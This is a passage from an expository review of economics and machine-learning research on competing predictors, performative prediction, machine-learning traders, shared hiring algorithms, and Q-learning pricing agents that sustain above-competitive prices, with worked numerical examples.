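where the second factor is 1 if α(x) is below 1/m and 0 if it is above. Users who look alike therefore lose nothing while the minority among them is large enough to be worth a firm's attention. The loss jumps to almost 1/m when the minority shrinks past that point, then falls to zero as the data becomes perfect. It can never exceed 1/m, so additional firms limit the damage. With two equal firms the reversal disappears, because a minority is never more than half and the loss simply equals the best single predictor's error.

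The reversal can return if one of the two firms is better known. Suppose users who find both firms equally good choose the better-known one 70 per cent of the time. The lesser-known firm gains by offering B once α passes 0.3, but the better-known firm then does best to copy it, and the lesser-known firm then does best to switch again. In equilibrium, both firms therefore choose at random, and the loss is (α − 0.3)(0.7 − α)/0.16. The loss drops from 0.3 to almost zero as α passes 0.3, then rises to 0.25 at α = 0.5.

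Jagadeesan and colleagues also ran experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with each image representing a user. Between three and eight firms each trained a linear predictor to distinguish cats, deer, dogs and frogs from birds, horses and four kinds of vehicle. Five older image networks supplied the features. Users chose among the firms with a little noise, and the firms took turns adjusting their predictors to gain market share until the shares had almost stopped changing.

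With three firms, users did better when the features came from a network called VGG16 than when they came from AlexNet, even though a single predictor made substantially more errors with VGG16. A single predictor also made more errors with AlexNet than with ResNet50, but users did better with AlexNet when there were five or eight firms and worse when there were three or four. In a version with ten classes, users did better with ResNet18 than with VGG16 for every number of firms tried, even though a single predictor made more errors with ResNet18.

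These experiments show that the reversal does not depend on the simplified mathematics, but they are less informative about how often it would occur in a real market. They scored the predictors on the images they were trained on, so the results leave out errors on new users. The main text gives 50,000 images for the two-class task, while the appendix gives 10,000. Firms in the model cannot set prices or collect data, and Jagadeesan and colleagues leave generative models to future work.

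### A market where competition helps

Einav and Rosenfeld (2025), in *A Market for Accuracy*, use almost the same model and find that competition improves welfare, which they define as the share of users for whom at least one firm is right. The main difference is that Jagadeesan and colleagues change the data and compare equilibria, while Einav and Rosenfeld keep the data fixed, start every firm with the same accurate predictor, and let the firms take turns responding to one another.

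They prove that welfare cannot fall when there are two firms, and a short argument extends the result to any number n. Suppose the starting predictor is right for a share a of users. Any firm can return to that predictor and split each of those users with at most n − 1 other firms, so it can always secure at least a/n of the market. Each firm must therefore earn at least a/n at equilibrium. In this model the firms' market shares add up to the share of users served, so at least a share a of users is served.

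In experiments with linear classifiers that used records of US defendants to predict new arrests, welfare rose by 28 per cent with two firms and 50 per cent with six. When the classifiers used census data to predict income, welfare rose by 17 and 23 per cent respectively. Two rounds of updates were enough to come close to equilibrium.

These findings are consistent with the earlier result. With the data held fixed, the loss given by the formula for equal firms is also never higher than that of the best single predictor. Einav and Rosenfeld found the same reversal when they varied the data. With two firms, the share of users in the arrest data who found a correct firm fell from 100 per cent with only two features to 84 per cent with all the features.

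This may have happened with only two firms because users choose differently in Einav and Rosenfeld's model, where those whom no firm classifies correctly leave the market. If three firms all offer A, each then earns (1 − α)/3 instead of the 1/3 it earns when every user must choose a provider. A firm therefore earns more by switching to B once α exceeds 1/4. At α = 0.3, one firm now switches and everyone is served, whereas 30 per cent of users lost out before. For two firms the threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/3, which makes a reversal possible. Firms thus have more reason to serve minorities when dissatisfied users can do without the service than when they must choose some provider.

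Both models also assume that users can tell, at least roughly, which firm is right for them. Suppose α is 0.4, two firms offer A, one offers B, and users choose a firm at random. The chance of a wrong answer is then 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 47 per cent, compared with 40 per cent if all three offered A. Variety helps only users who can find the right firm. Users may find it even harder to judge whether a model is aligned with their interests, which is a separate question from accuracy.

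The firms also need information about their rivals. In Einav and Rosenfeld's method, a firm trains an ordinary classifier but weights each example by 1/(1 + κ), where κ is the number of rivals that already classify it correctly. An example that three rivals classify correctly therefore gets a quarter of the weight of one that no rival classifies correctly. The firm needs only this count, not its rivals' models, but Einav and Rosenfeld acknowledge that real firms may keep even that information private. Jagadeesan and colleagues also let each firm respond to its rivals' actual predictors, so neither paper shows what happens when firms have to guess what their rivals predict.

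The order in which firms move mostly affects which one wins. With two firms, the second mover usually took more of the market, by a median of 4.8 percentage points. With three or more, moving first was better. In one three-firm market built on the arrest data, the first mover took the largest share, 36 per cent, with a classifier that was right less than half the time. It was the only firm to predict correctly for 28.5 per cent of users, while its more accurate rivals mostly served the same users as each other.

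### Data that follows the customer

The firms described so far learn from a sample of the whole population, but a working service learns mostly from its own customers. *Competing AI* (Ginart, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), an early study, simulates the consequences. Each predictor starts with a small random sample. Users then arrive one at a time and choose a predictor, and only the chosen predictor receives and learns from that user's data. This is a form of performative prediction, because each predictor's accuracy affects the data it receives next.

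Firms in this simulation specialise without planning to. A predictor that starts slightly better on one kind of user attracts more of those users, and their data improves it further. In one experiment, four neural networks competed to recognise five hand gestures, each starting from three examples. When users could reliably tell which network was right, each network became good at one or two gestures and poor at the rest. With eight competitors on census data, one network came to favour men and another women.

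Ginart and colleagues separated the effect of competition from that of having less data by comparing it with a baseline in which the winner of each round received a random user's data instead. Competition lowered the predictors' accuracy over the whole population, and the loss grew as users became better at choosing. For linear regression with perfectly informed users, they prove that in some populations the average error of k competitors is at least 2k/(k + 1) times that of a single predictor. That is at least a third more error with two firms and nearly double with many. The lower accuracy across the population matters to a firm that later wants to expand beyond its existing customers.

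Users can still gain, since they don't choose firms at random. But dividing the same data among more firms makes each one weaker. Take the accuracies that Ginart and colleagues use as an illustration. A single predictor with all the data is right 90 per cent of the time, two with half the data each are right 85 per cent of the time, and barely trained ones are right 55 per cent of the time. Assume that their errors are independent and that a user is five times as likely to pick a given correct predictor as a given wrong one. With two predictors, both are right 72.25 per cent of the time and exactly one is right 25.5 per cent of the time. Users get a correct answer in

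0.7225 + 0.255 × 5/6 = 0.935

of cases, better than with the single predictor. With a very large number of barely trained predictors, the figure is (5 × 0.55)/(5 × 0.55 + 0.45), or about 86 per cent. The best number of firms lies somewhere in between. In the gesture simulations with nearest-neighbour predictors, which copy the answer of the most similar past example, it was 16.

The total amount of data was fixed in these simulations, and each user appeared only once. In a second set, users returned repeatedly and learned which recommendation service suited them. As before, specialisation reduced performance over the general population, and too many services hurt users.

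### When firms specialise and when they converge

Firms can also specialise deliberately. *Heterogeneous Data Game* (Xu, Wang and Li, 2025) studies customers that are whole sources of data, such as hospitals with different kinds of patients. Each source accounts for a known share of the market and has its own ideal model. Every firm offers one linear model to all the sources.

Suppose first that each hospital always picks the model with the lowest error on its own patients. With two firms, an equilibrium in which each firm commits to a single model exists only if some hospital makes up at least half the market, and both firms then build that hospital's ideal model. Otherwise, one of them can always gain by changing its model. If three hospitals account for 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the market, then whatever model one firm offers, the other can offer a slightly different one that suits two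 hospitals better and the third worse. The second firm then wins at least 60 per cent of the market, but the first can respond in the same way.

With more firms, specialisation can be stable, but small sources may have no model built for them. In one example, four sources account for 60, 35, 3 and 2 per cent of the market, and the third resembles the first while the fourth resembles the second. With ten firms, six build the ideal model for the largest source and four build the ideal model for the second largest. Each of the six earns 10.5 per cent of the market and each of the four earns 9.25 per cent. A firm that served only the third source would earn 3 per cent, so the two small sources have to use models built for the large ones. Xu and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for any number of firms from 8 to 19.

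The result changes if hospitals often pick a model that isn't the best for them. A small improvement on any source then wins a firm a little extra business, whereas with precise choices a firm gains nothing from a source unless its model is the best one there. Firms therefore benefit from doing fairly well on every source. When choices are noisy enough, the only equilibrium is for every firm to offer the same model, the one with the lowest average error across the whole market. Firms thus tend to offer more varied models when buyers are better informed.

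At intermediate levels of noise, firms can all offer the same model or split between different ones. Xu and colleagues describe eight firms serving two sources that hold 53 and 47 per cent of the market. Each firm chooses a model between 0, the second source's ideal, and 1, the first's. In one equilibrium all eight firms choose 0.53, while in another four choose about 0.76 and four about 0.30. The customers and their behaviour are the same in both, so even complete knowledge of demand would not be enough to predict whether the firms would all offer the same model.

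## Models of feedback through data, prices and shared models

The firms in the last section competed for users whose needs did not depend on the firms' predictions. But many predictions change what they predict. A bank that expects an applicant to default will charge her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce a general theory of such feedback. Market prices can carry feedback too, because traders' programs learn from prices and also move them. And when many decision-makers rely on one model, each affects what is left for the others.

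### Retraining on data the model has changed

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, ℓ(z; θ) for its loss on a data point z, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises once people respond to the model. A firm that keeps retraining picks, at each step t, the model that would have done best on the data its current model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

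A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, so two models whose parameters are one unit apart produce data at most ε apart. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change. The loss's minimum curvature is γ, so a high γ means that the loss rises steeply around the best model. The shift in the data therefore changes the slope by at most εβ and moves the best model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, every round of retraining brings the two models closer together.

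Suppose a website estimates the average price of a flat in a town, in units of £10,000, and buyers and sellers partly rely on the estimate. When the site publishes θ, flats sell for 10 + 0.6θ on average. With squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 2, so γ/β is 1, and ε is 0.6. Starting from an estimate of 0, retraining gives 10, 16, 19.6, 21.76 and so on. Each round closes 40 per cent of the remaining gap to 25 (£250,000). An estimate of 25 matches the average sale price exactly, but partly because the market has followed it.

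If a second site has the same influence as the first, flats sell for 10 + 0.6(θ₁ + θ₂). If both sites start at 0 and retrain together, their estimates go to 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.68, and keep growing. Either site's estimate would settle if the other's were held fixed, so testing each site alone would not reveal this growth. The example assumes that the second site adds to the first one's influence. If the two sites split that influence, at 0.3 each, their estimates would converge to 25 as before.

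Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022) give a general condition for n learners in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*. Retraining converges if the square root of the sum of the squares of the learners' εβ/γ values is below 1, where each learner's ε now measures how much its data respond to a joint change in everybody's models. For the two property sites, raising both estimates by 1 is a joint move of √2 and raises the price by 1.2, so each site's ε is 1.2/√2, or about 0.85. Each site's value is below 1, but the combined value is √(0.72 + 0.72) = 1.2, so the condition fails. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that this condition gets harder to satisfy as learners are added. If each property site had an influence of only 0.1, retraining would converge with nine sites but not with ten.

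Learning more slowly would not help the two sites, because at any speed each site's estimate pushes up the price that the other learns from. It can help when predictions push the outcome the other way, as when a forecast of heavy traffic keeps drivers off a road. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies several predictors of one outcome with this negative feedback. If they all learn slowly enough, they converge to a stable point that also has the lowest total error. But at any fixed learning rate, a large enough total influence from the predictors can lead to chaos in the mathematical sense, where tiny differences between starting points grow until nobody can forecast the path.

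A simpler calculation shows why the number of predictors matters. Suppose the outcome is 10 minus 0.6 times the sum of all predictions, and each predictor moves a tenth of the way towards the latest outcome. Swings in the predictions shrink over time with 31 identical predictors but grow with 32. Predictions in Piliouras and Yu's model are bounded, so instability there leads to chaos instead of endlessly growing swings.

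### When the data jump

The condition on ε rules out sudden jumps in the data, which are common when people act on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo give the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In an extreme version, students predicted to have less than an even chance all get help and graduate, while the rest get no help and don't graduate. A model retrained on the latest students then alternates forever between predicting 0 and 1, and no single model is stable. Even without jumps, stable models can be hard to find. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding one becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium once εβ/γ is only slightly above 1.

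Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by letting the learner choose at random among all the models it has used so far. This mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. They prove that any no-regret learner approaches a stable mixture, however people respond to its predictions. The result extends to any number of no-regret learners in a shared environment, by much the same reasoning that shows no-regret learning leads to coarse correlated equilibrium. In the school example, a model trained on data from all past rounds instead of only the latest approaches a prediction of 1/2, which is also the best available prediction.

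Farina and Perdomo suggest that this explains why common training methods prevent runaway feedback. But their theorem assumes that losses are bounded, and the bound itself can account for much of the stability. Suppose the two property sites are not allowed to publish estimates above 100, or £1 million. Even if they learn from all past sales, their estimates still climb to the cap, only more slowly. Flats then sell for £1.3 million, but the outcome counts as stable because £1 million is the closest permitted estimate.

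### Stable models can still be bad ones

A stable model has the lowest possible loss on the data it produces, but a different model might have a lower loss on the data that it would produce. Perdomo and colleagues call the model with the lowest loss on its own data performatively optimal. Their example is a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. With numbers chosen for illustration, let the predicted chance of heads be 0.5 + θ and the true chance be 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable model has θ = 0.25, so it correctly predicts a 75 per cent chance, with a mean squared error of 0.1875. The optimal model has θ = 1/3. It predicts 83 per cent when the true chance is 77 per cent, yet its error is only 0.1833, because the exaggerated prediction makes the outcome less uncertain. A learner that minimises this kind of loss can therefore do better by influencing people's behaviour than by predicting it accurately.

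Retraining can even end at the worst possible model, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic show in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021). Suppose that a bike-hire firm with θ bikes pays θ²/2 to run them and earns z per bike, and that a denser network attracts more riders, so z = 0.6θ. Each month, the firm treats last month's z as fixed, ignoring the riders that its own bikes attract. It therefore chooses θ = z, which is 40 per cent smaller than its current fleet, so the fleet shrinks towards zero. But the firm's true profit is 0.6θ² − θ²/2 = 0.1θ², which is lowest at zero.

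With several learners, a Nash equilibrium requires each one to account for how its model changes its own data. In a performatively stable equilibrium, each learner ignores that effect. Narang and colleagues find that stable equilibria are easier to reach, but do not determine which kind is better for society.

### Prices as data

A market price can reflect information that no single trader has. If many traders have independent, imperfect estimates of an asset's value, those with high estimates buy and those with low estimates sell. The price then comes to reflect something like an average, in which individual errors mostly cancel. In Hellwig's standard 1980 model, each trader uses Bayes' rule to combine a private signal with the market price, and random changes in supply add noise to the price. As this noise shrinks, the price approaches the best estimate anyone could make from all the signals.

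*Equilibrium Information Aggregation under Machine Learning* (Ellis, Piccione and Zhang, 2026) keeps Hellwig's market but replaces Bayes' rule with a learning algorithm called a Chow-Liu tree. The algorithm approximates the relationships among many variables by keeping only some of the links between pairs, with no loops. When the variables are normally distributed, it keeps the strongest correlations that don't form a loop. In the simplest version, a trader's data cover the asset's value, her own signal and the price, so the tree keeps the two strongest of the three links.

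The trader's behavior depends on which link the tree drops. Without the link between signal and price, she uses both to predict the value. Without the link between signal and value, she assumes that the price already contains anything useful in her signal, so she ignores the signal. Without the link between price and value, she relies on her signal alone.

An equilibrium has to meet three requirements. Each trader buys the amount that maximises her expected utility, given her tree and what she observes. Each tree is the best fit to the data that the market generates. Supply equals demand whatever the signals are. Identical traders can end up with different trees if two trees fit equally well.

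The price in such a market cannot come close to revealing all of the traders' information. If it did, it would contain each trader's signal, including the signal's error, and so would be more closely correlated with that signal than the asset's true value is. Every trader's tree would then drop the link between her signal and the value, and she would ignore her signal. But a price cannot reveal signals that nobody acts on, so it must be uninformative enough that some traders keep using their own.

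The loss can be substantial when there are few independent sources of information. In an example with five groups of traders, each group has one signal, and the asset's value varies as much as the errors in the signals do. With almost no supply noise, the price in Hellwig's model accounts for about 83 per cent of the variation in value. For tree-using traders, the figure is 69 per cent under the formulas of Ellis and colleagues.

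Reducing the supply noise further does not close this gap, because fewer traders then use their own signals. If supply has a standard deviation of 0.01 and traders' risk tolerance is 1, only about 0.4 per cent of traders do so. Halving the supply noise halves that share, so the noise distorts the price as much as before. More independent signals do narrow the gap, from 14 percentage points to about one with 100 groups, though it closes more slowly than the gap between Hellwig's price and full information.

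Each trader still has good reason to use the algorithm. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally infeasible with many variables, and a tree reduces her uncertainty at least as much as the price alone would reduce a Bayesian's. Her private signal also stays valuable because the price never fully reveals it. This offers an answer to the old puzzle of why traders pay for information if prices already contain it. But when everyone uses the algorithm, the price is less informative than it would be among Bayesian traders, and more volatile when supply noise is small.

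That comparison is with traders who reason perfectly, so it does not show that prices were more informative before machine learning. The loss also depends on the restriction to simple trees. With only three variables, an ordinary regression of value on signal and price would recover the Bayesian rule and eliminate the loss. Ellis and colleagues suggest in reply, without proof, that real markets produce so many prices that even very large models may fall short in the same way.

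### Shopping agents whose errors move prices

Prices for ordinary goods also carry information about what buyers want. A small model shows how much this depends on each of Hadfield and Koh's conditions for shopping agents: small buyers, and errors that are independent and average zero. Suppose a good's price moves one for one with the average valuation of N equally large buyers. Each agent misjudges its user's valuation by about £10, and the errors of any two agents have correlation r. The variance of the average error is then

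100 × (1/N + r(1 − 1/N)).

With 10,000 agents, a correlation of just 0.1 between their errors raises the typical error in the price from ten pence to about £3.16, and adding more agents barely reduces it. If the errors do not average to zero, the bias passes into the price in full. A £10 error by a buyer that makes up a fifth of demand also moves the price by about £2, even if every other agent is accurate.

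Hadfield and Koh also warn that third parties might manipulate agents' choices. A trick that works on one copy of a model would probably work on the other copies, so manipulation could create both bias and correlation. The size of r for deployed models has to be measured, because it cannot be derived from the theoretical model.

### Employers who share a ranking

Shared errors can do harm even where no price is involved. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same pool. Each firm hires the best remaining candidate according to either its own ranking or an algorithm's, which is more accurate but identical for both firms. Welfare is the total quality of the people hired.

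In a similar example, two firms are hiring, and one candidate is worth 1 to whichever firm hires her, while the many others are worth 0. A firm's own evaluation ranks her first half the time and otherwise far down the list. The algorithm ranks her first 70 per cent of the time. If both firms do their own evaluations, at least one ranks her first 75 per cent of the time, so each firm hires her with probability 0.375.

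If one firm switches to the algorithm, its chance of hiring the outstanding candidate rises from 0.375 to 0.525, and its rival's falls to 0.325. The rival then does better to switch too, which gives each firm a chance of 0.35. Each firm is better off using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both end up with a lower chance than they started with, because when the algorithm misses the candidate, both firms miss her. The chance that either firm hires her would be highest, at 0.85, if exactly one used the algorithm.

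Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that two firms can both end up worse off by adopting the same, more accurate hiring algorithm if two conditions hold. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first name on either list must be better on average than the second name on the same list, so a firm whose first choice is taken gains more from an independent ranking than from the next name on a shared one. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking, since good candidates are then more likely to remain. Under these conditions, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both will adopt and that leaves both worse off, as the extra road does to drivers in Braess's network.

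Whether the conditions hold depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. They always hold in the Mallows model, where a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. In the Plackett-Luce model, also common, the rest of a list is as good as a fresh ranking once the top candidate is gone, so a firm does equally well with a shared ranking or a separate one. With a third type of error and 15 candidates, a firm could do better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

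The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's numerical examples are mostly small. In one example with two firms and three candidates, welfare is about 4 per cent lower with the shared algorithm. In another with three firms, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Kleinberg and Raghavan also show that hiring can have positive value under the best arrangement but negative value at equilibrium, though only if some hires cost more than they produce.

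Later work extends the model to markets where applicants also have preferences among firms. According to *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Peng and Garg's results for such markets suggest that a shared ranking can be arbitrarily worse than independent ones. But the paper argues that the loss is modest if firms can choose whether to adopt the shared ranking, and supports this with simulations of firms hiring in turn and of firms hiring at the same time.

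Firms' freedom to choose how they evaluate candidates limits the loss, as the example of the outstanding candidate shows. If a third firm joins and all three use the algorithm, each hires her with probability 0.233. A firm that returned to its own evaluation would hire her with probability 0.267, so the three would not all keep using the algorithm. With two firms, the algorithm must be good enough that both choose it, which keeps the loss below one ninth of what the two would achieve on their own, however accurate their private evaluations are.

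*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the welfare loss in a hiring market with shared advice. It concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare in that market, but leaves open whether this holds in other models. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that welfare can improve greatly when firms act strategically on the algorithm's output instead of simply following its recommendation.

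Particular applicants can lose a lot even when the total quality of hires falls only slightly. If every employer in the example used the algorithm, the outstanding candidate would go unhired 30 per cent of the time, however many employers she applied to. If ten employers evaluated her independently instead, all ten would overlook her only about once in a thousand times.

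## Simulated pricing and trading by reinforcement learners

The theorems on no-regret learning reveal little about programs that remember past prices and take future profits into account. Such a program could respond to a rival's price cut by lowering its own price, which is how human cartels deter their members from undercutting one another. No general theorem establishes what behavior these programs settle into when they compete, so economists simulate them, mostly with an algorithm called Q-learning.

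### How a Q-learning seller sets prices

A Q-learning seller keeps a table with a row for each state of the market it can recognise and a column for each price it can charge. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total profit, present and future, from charging price a in state s. After each period, the seller updates only the entry it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [π + δ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)].

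π is the profit the seller has just earned, and s′ is the state that follows. The discount factor δ sets how much next period's profit counts compared with today's, and the learning rate α sets how far each new experience moves the estimate. If α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, the old entry is 6.40, the profit is 0.327 and the best entry in the next row is 6.50, then the new entry is 0.85 × 6.40 + 0.15 × (0.327 + 0.95 × 6.50), or about 6.42.

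The seller usually charges the price with the highest entry in the current row, but sometimes picks a price at random to learn about alternatives. A lone Q-learner in a stable environment will eventually find the best strategy if it explores enough. Two sellers that learn at the same time have no such guarantee, because each seller's environment changes as the other learns.

### A market with two sellers

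Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two Q-learners in a market with what economists call logit demand. Each buyer chooses one of two similar products or neither, and seller 1's share of buyers is

q₁ = e₁/(e₁ + e₂ + 1), where eᵢ = exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25).

In this formula, 2 is the quality of each product and 0.25 measures how different the products seem to buyers. The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. Each unit costs 1 to make, so a seller earns (p − 1)q.

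A seller's best price against a given rival satisfies p − 1 = 0.25/(1 − q), where q is the share of buyers it serves. The Nash price is 1.473, because when both sellers charge it, each serves 47.1 per cent of buyers and meets this condition. A monopolist that owned both products would account for the sales each takes from the other, so its condition is p − 1 = 0.25/(1 − 2q), which gives a price of 1.925. Profit per product is 0.223 at the Nash price and 0.337 at the monopoly price.

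If both sellers charge 1.80, each earns 0.327, so the profit gain is about 0.9, even though the price is only 72 per cent of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. But a seller that cut its price to about 1.61 while its rival stayed at 1.80 would earn 0.364 for one period, 0.037 more. A single later period at the Nash price would cost it 0.104, so even a short price war could make the cut unprofitable.

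Calvano and colleagues gave the sellers 15 possible prices, from 1.43 to 1.97. Each seller observed both prices from the previous period, so its table had 225 rows and 3,375 entries. In period t, a seller chose its price at random with probability exp(−βt). In the main experiment β was 4 × 10⁻⁶, so this probability was 67 per cent after 100,000 periods and less than 2 per cent after a million. Random choice alone gave each entry about 20 updates. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 separate sessions, and a session ended once neither seller's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods.

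The average profit gain in the main experiment was 0.85. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, and it was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. Halving one seller's cost lowered the gain only from 0.85 to 0.76. Random entry and exit by one firm restrained prices more, but the gain was still not far below 0.60. Both sellers settled on the same constant price in 28 per cent of sessions, and in the others their prices differed or moved in cycles.

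### The forced price cut

High prices alone do not show that the sellers have learned to collude, since they may just not have learned that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore changed the conditions that make punishment possible. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, so that future losses mattered little, the profit gain fell to 0.16. Sellers with no memory of past prices also priced almost competitively.

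Next, the researchers took pairs of sellers that had finished learning, forced one to undercut the other for a single period, and then let both return to their learned strategies. The other seller responded by cutting its own price. For example, when both had been charging 1.78, the other seller cut its price to about 1.54. Prices typically returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the undercutting seller's discounted profits by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

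Calvano and colleagues conclude that the programs had learned to punish price cuts and then raise prices again. After a small forced cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before recovering. The researchers argue that this would be unlikely if the system were simply returning to its stable prices.

### Slow learning and unfamiliar rivals

At a moderate rate of exploration, the sellers needed 850,000 periods on average to finish learning. If they changed prices every five minutes, this would take about eight years. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before learning ends, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it in a real market.

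Training in advance helps less if a program has learned to coordinate with only one partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired sellers from different sessions and let them keep learning, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the way in under a tenth of the original training time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the exercise with learning switched off. Their measure, based on prices instead of profits but again with 0 for Nash and 1 for monopoly, fell from 0.67 to 0.13 when sellers faced others they hadn't trained with.

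A pricing program that reacts to less information may be better at colluding with a new rival. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe a study by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which sellers that considered only their own last price continued to collude with unfamiliar partners. A seller that also reacts to its rival's price can overfit to one rival's behavior.

Neural networks can learn faster because what they learn about one price also changes their estimates for similar prices. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of this research, describes an experiment in the same market with a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network instead of a table. The network learned to collude sooner but ended with slightly lower profits. When it faced an ordinary Q-learner, however, it exploited the slower program instead of colluding with it. Simulations that pair a program with a copy of itself may therefore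 overstate the risk of collusion if rivals use different software.

*By Fair Means or Foul* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2024) tested groups of three and five sellers that used deep Q-networks or another common method, proximal policy optimization. Prices again rose above the competitive level, even when sellers could not see their rivals' prices. Punishment explains that result poorly, because sellers cannot respond directly to a price cut they cannot see. When prices were visible, they averaged above the monopoly level, partly because sellers raised and lowered them together. Well-coordinated sellers would have no reason to charge more than the monopoly price on average.

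### Prices that sellers stop trying

High prices can also persist because sellers have outdated estimates of what a lower price would earn. Suppose two sellers in the market above maximize only current profit and both charge 1.80. Each earns 0.327, but either could earn 0.364 by cutting its price to 1.61. If one of them last tried 1.61 when its rival was still choosing prices at random, and earned 0.313 on average, its table now ranks 1.61 below 1.80. Once it stops experimenting, it never tries 1.61 again, so the entry is never corrected.

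The seller would not miss this opportunity if it also updated its entries for the prices it did not choose. After each period, it would calculate what 1.61 would have earned against the rival's actual price, and the entry for 1.61 would rise from 0.313 towards 0.364. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024) found that this kind of updating brings short-sighted sellers' prices down to the competitive level. The seller must know how much it would have sold at other prices, so a firm that understands demand well may compete harder than one that learns only from its own sales.

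Abada and Lambin (2023) also attribute seemingly collusive prices to insufficient exploration, according to *Learning to Charge More* (2025). That paper derives conditions under which high prices become permanent once experimentation ends, and a lower bound on the probability that they emerge. Both results hold for any number of Q-learning sellers and any finite set of prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites simulations in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude.

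In a later paper, Calvano and colleagues responded by separating "genuine" collusion, which rests on rewards and punishments, from "spurious" collusion, in which sellers merely overlook a profitable price cut. In one variant of the team's 2020 experiment, sellers colluded almost perfectly when every entry in the table began at the same high value and they never chose at random. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Calvano and colleagues accept that high prices from such optimistic starting values are spurious, but classify the main 2020 result as genuine because of the sellers' response to forced price cuts and the effect of the discount factor.

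The 2020 simulations also give some reason to doubt that insufficient exploration is the whole explanation. Profit gains tended to be highest when sellers explored extensively, although they fell beyond a certain point. This is compatible with the finding that enough exploration prevents collusion, because a seller learns about its options by trying random prices, but those prices also disrupt what its rival has learned.

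### Whether the sellers really punish

The forced cut tests only one way of undercutting. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, den Boer and colleagues showed that strategies that are neither equilibria nor punishment schemes can produce the same pattern, in which the rival also cuts its price, prices recover and the original cut is unprofitable. Ruling this out would require checking every possible deviation. They did this by enumeration for sellers with only two prices, but with 15 prices there are far too many strategies to list.

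Lopes de Moraes and De Losso avoided this problem for 1,024 pairs trained in the same kind of market. They froze one seller's table, which made its response to every situation predictable, and calculated the most profitable plan against it. The forced one-period price cut still lost money in 92 per cent of pairs. But the best plan earned 17.5 per cent more than the learned strategy on average, and in all but one pair, at least one seller could gain by switching to it.

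Calvano and colleagues found an equilibrium in about half of their sessions, and in the rest a seller could gain only a tiny amount by deviating. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation let a seller change its price once before returning to its learned strategy, whereas theirs lets the seller plan every later price too. The difference matters because a seller rarely visits the states that follow a price cut, so it learns little about what to do in them. A seller that plans well can cut its price and then do better in the price war than it would by following its learned strategy.

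Their main simulations ran for a fixed 2 million periods and restarted the market every 10,000, which might have left the strategies less refined. They therefore trained five pairs under the original stopping rule. The gain from the best plan was smaller but still 10.4 per cent, though five pairs is a small sample.

Sellers also appear to punish rivals for raising prices. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, its rival cut its own price from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average, much as it did after an undercut. Epivent and Lambin had already reported such price wars after increases. These cuts could still be genuine punishment, since a cartel rule could in principle punish any departure from the agreed price. Another test provides stronger evidence against the idea that sellers understand threats. Each seller faced a program that would charge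 a high price until undercut and then revert to the Nash price forever. Within four periods, 77 per cent of sellers had undercut it, and cooperation never resumed.

The return to high prices has a simpler explanation too. Two frozen tables determine the next pair of prices from the last pair, and there are only 225 possible pairs, so prices must eventually repeat. In 89 per cent of trained pairs of tables, every starting point led to the same fixed prices or the same cycle, so prices would have returned there after any disturbance. Even with tables filled with random numbers, prices returned after 70 per cent of forced cuts, although they took nearly three times as long. Calvano and colleagues had found the same convergence from every starting point in 92 per cent of their sessions, but interpreted it as evidence that sellers reliably restart cooperation. Their point about small cuts counts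 less against this explanation, because prices in such a system can jump around before they settle.

Both sets of simulations produced similarly high prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's average score of 0.67 on the price scale corresponds to a common price of about 1.775, which in the market above gives a profit gain of about 0.87, close to the 0.85 that Calvano and colleagues reported. But the results diverge when sellers can choose from more prices. With 100 prices, Calvano and colleagues found a profit gain of 0.70, whereas Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's price score fell to 0.24, equivalent to a profit gain of roughly 0.37. The fixed training period may account for some of this difference, since a larger table takes longer to learn.

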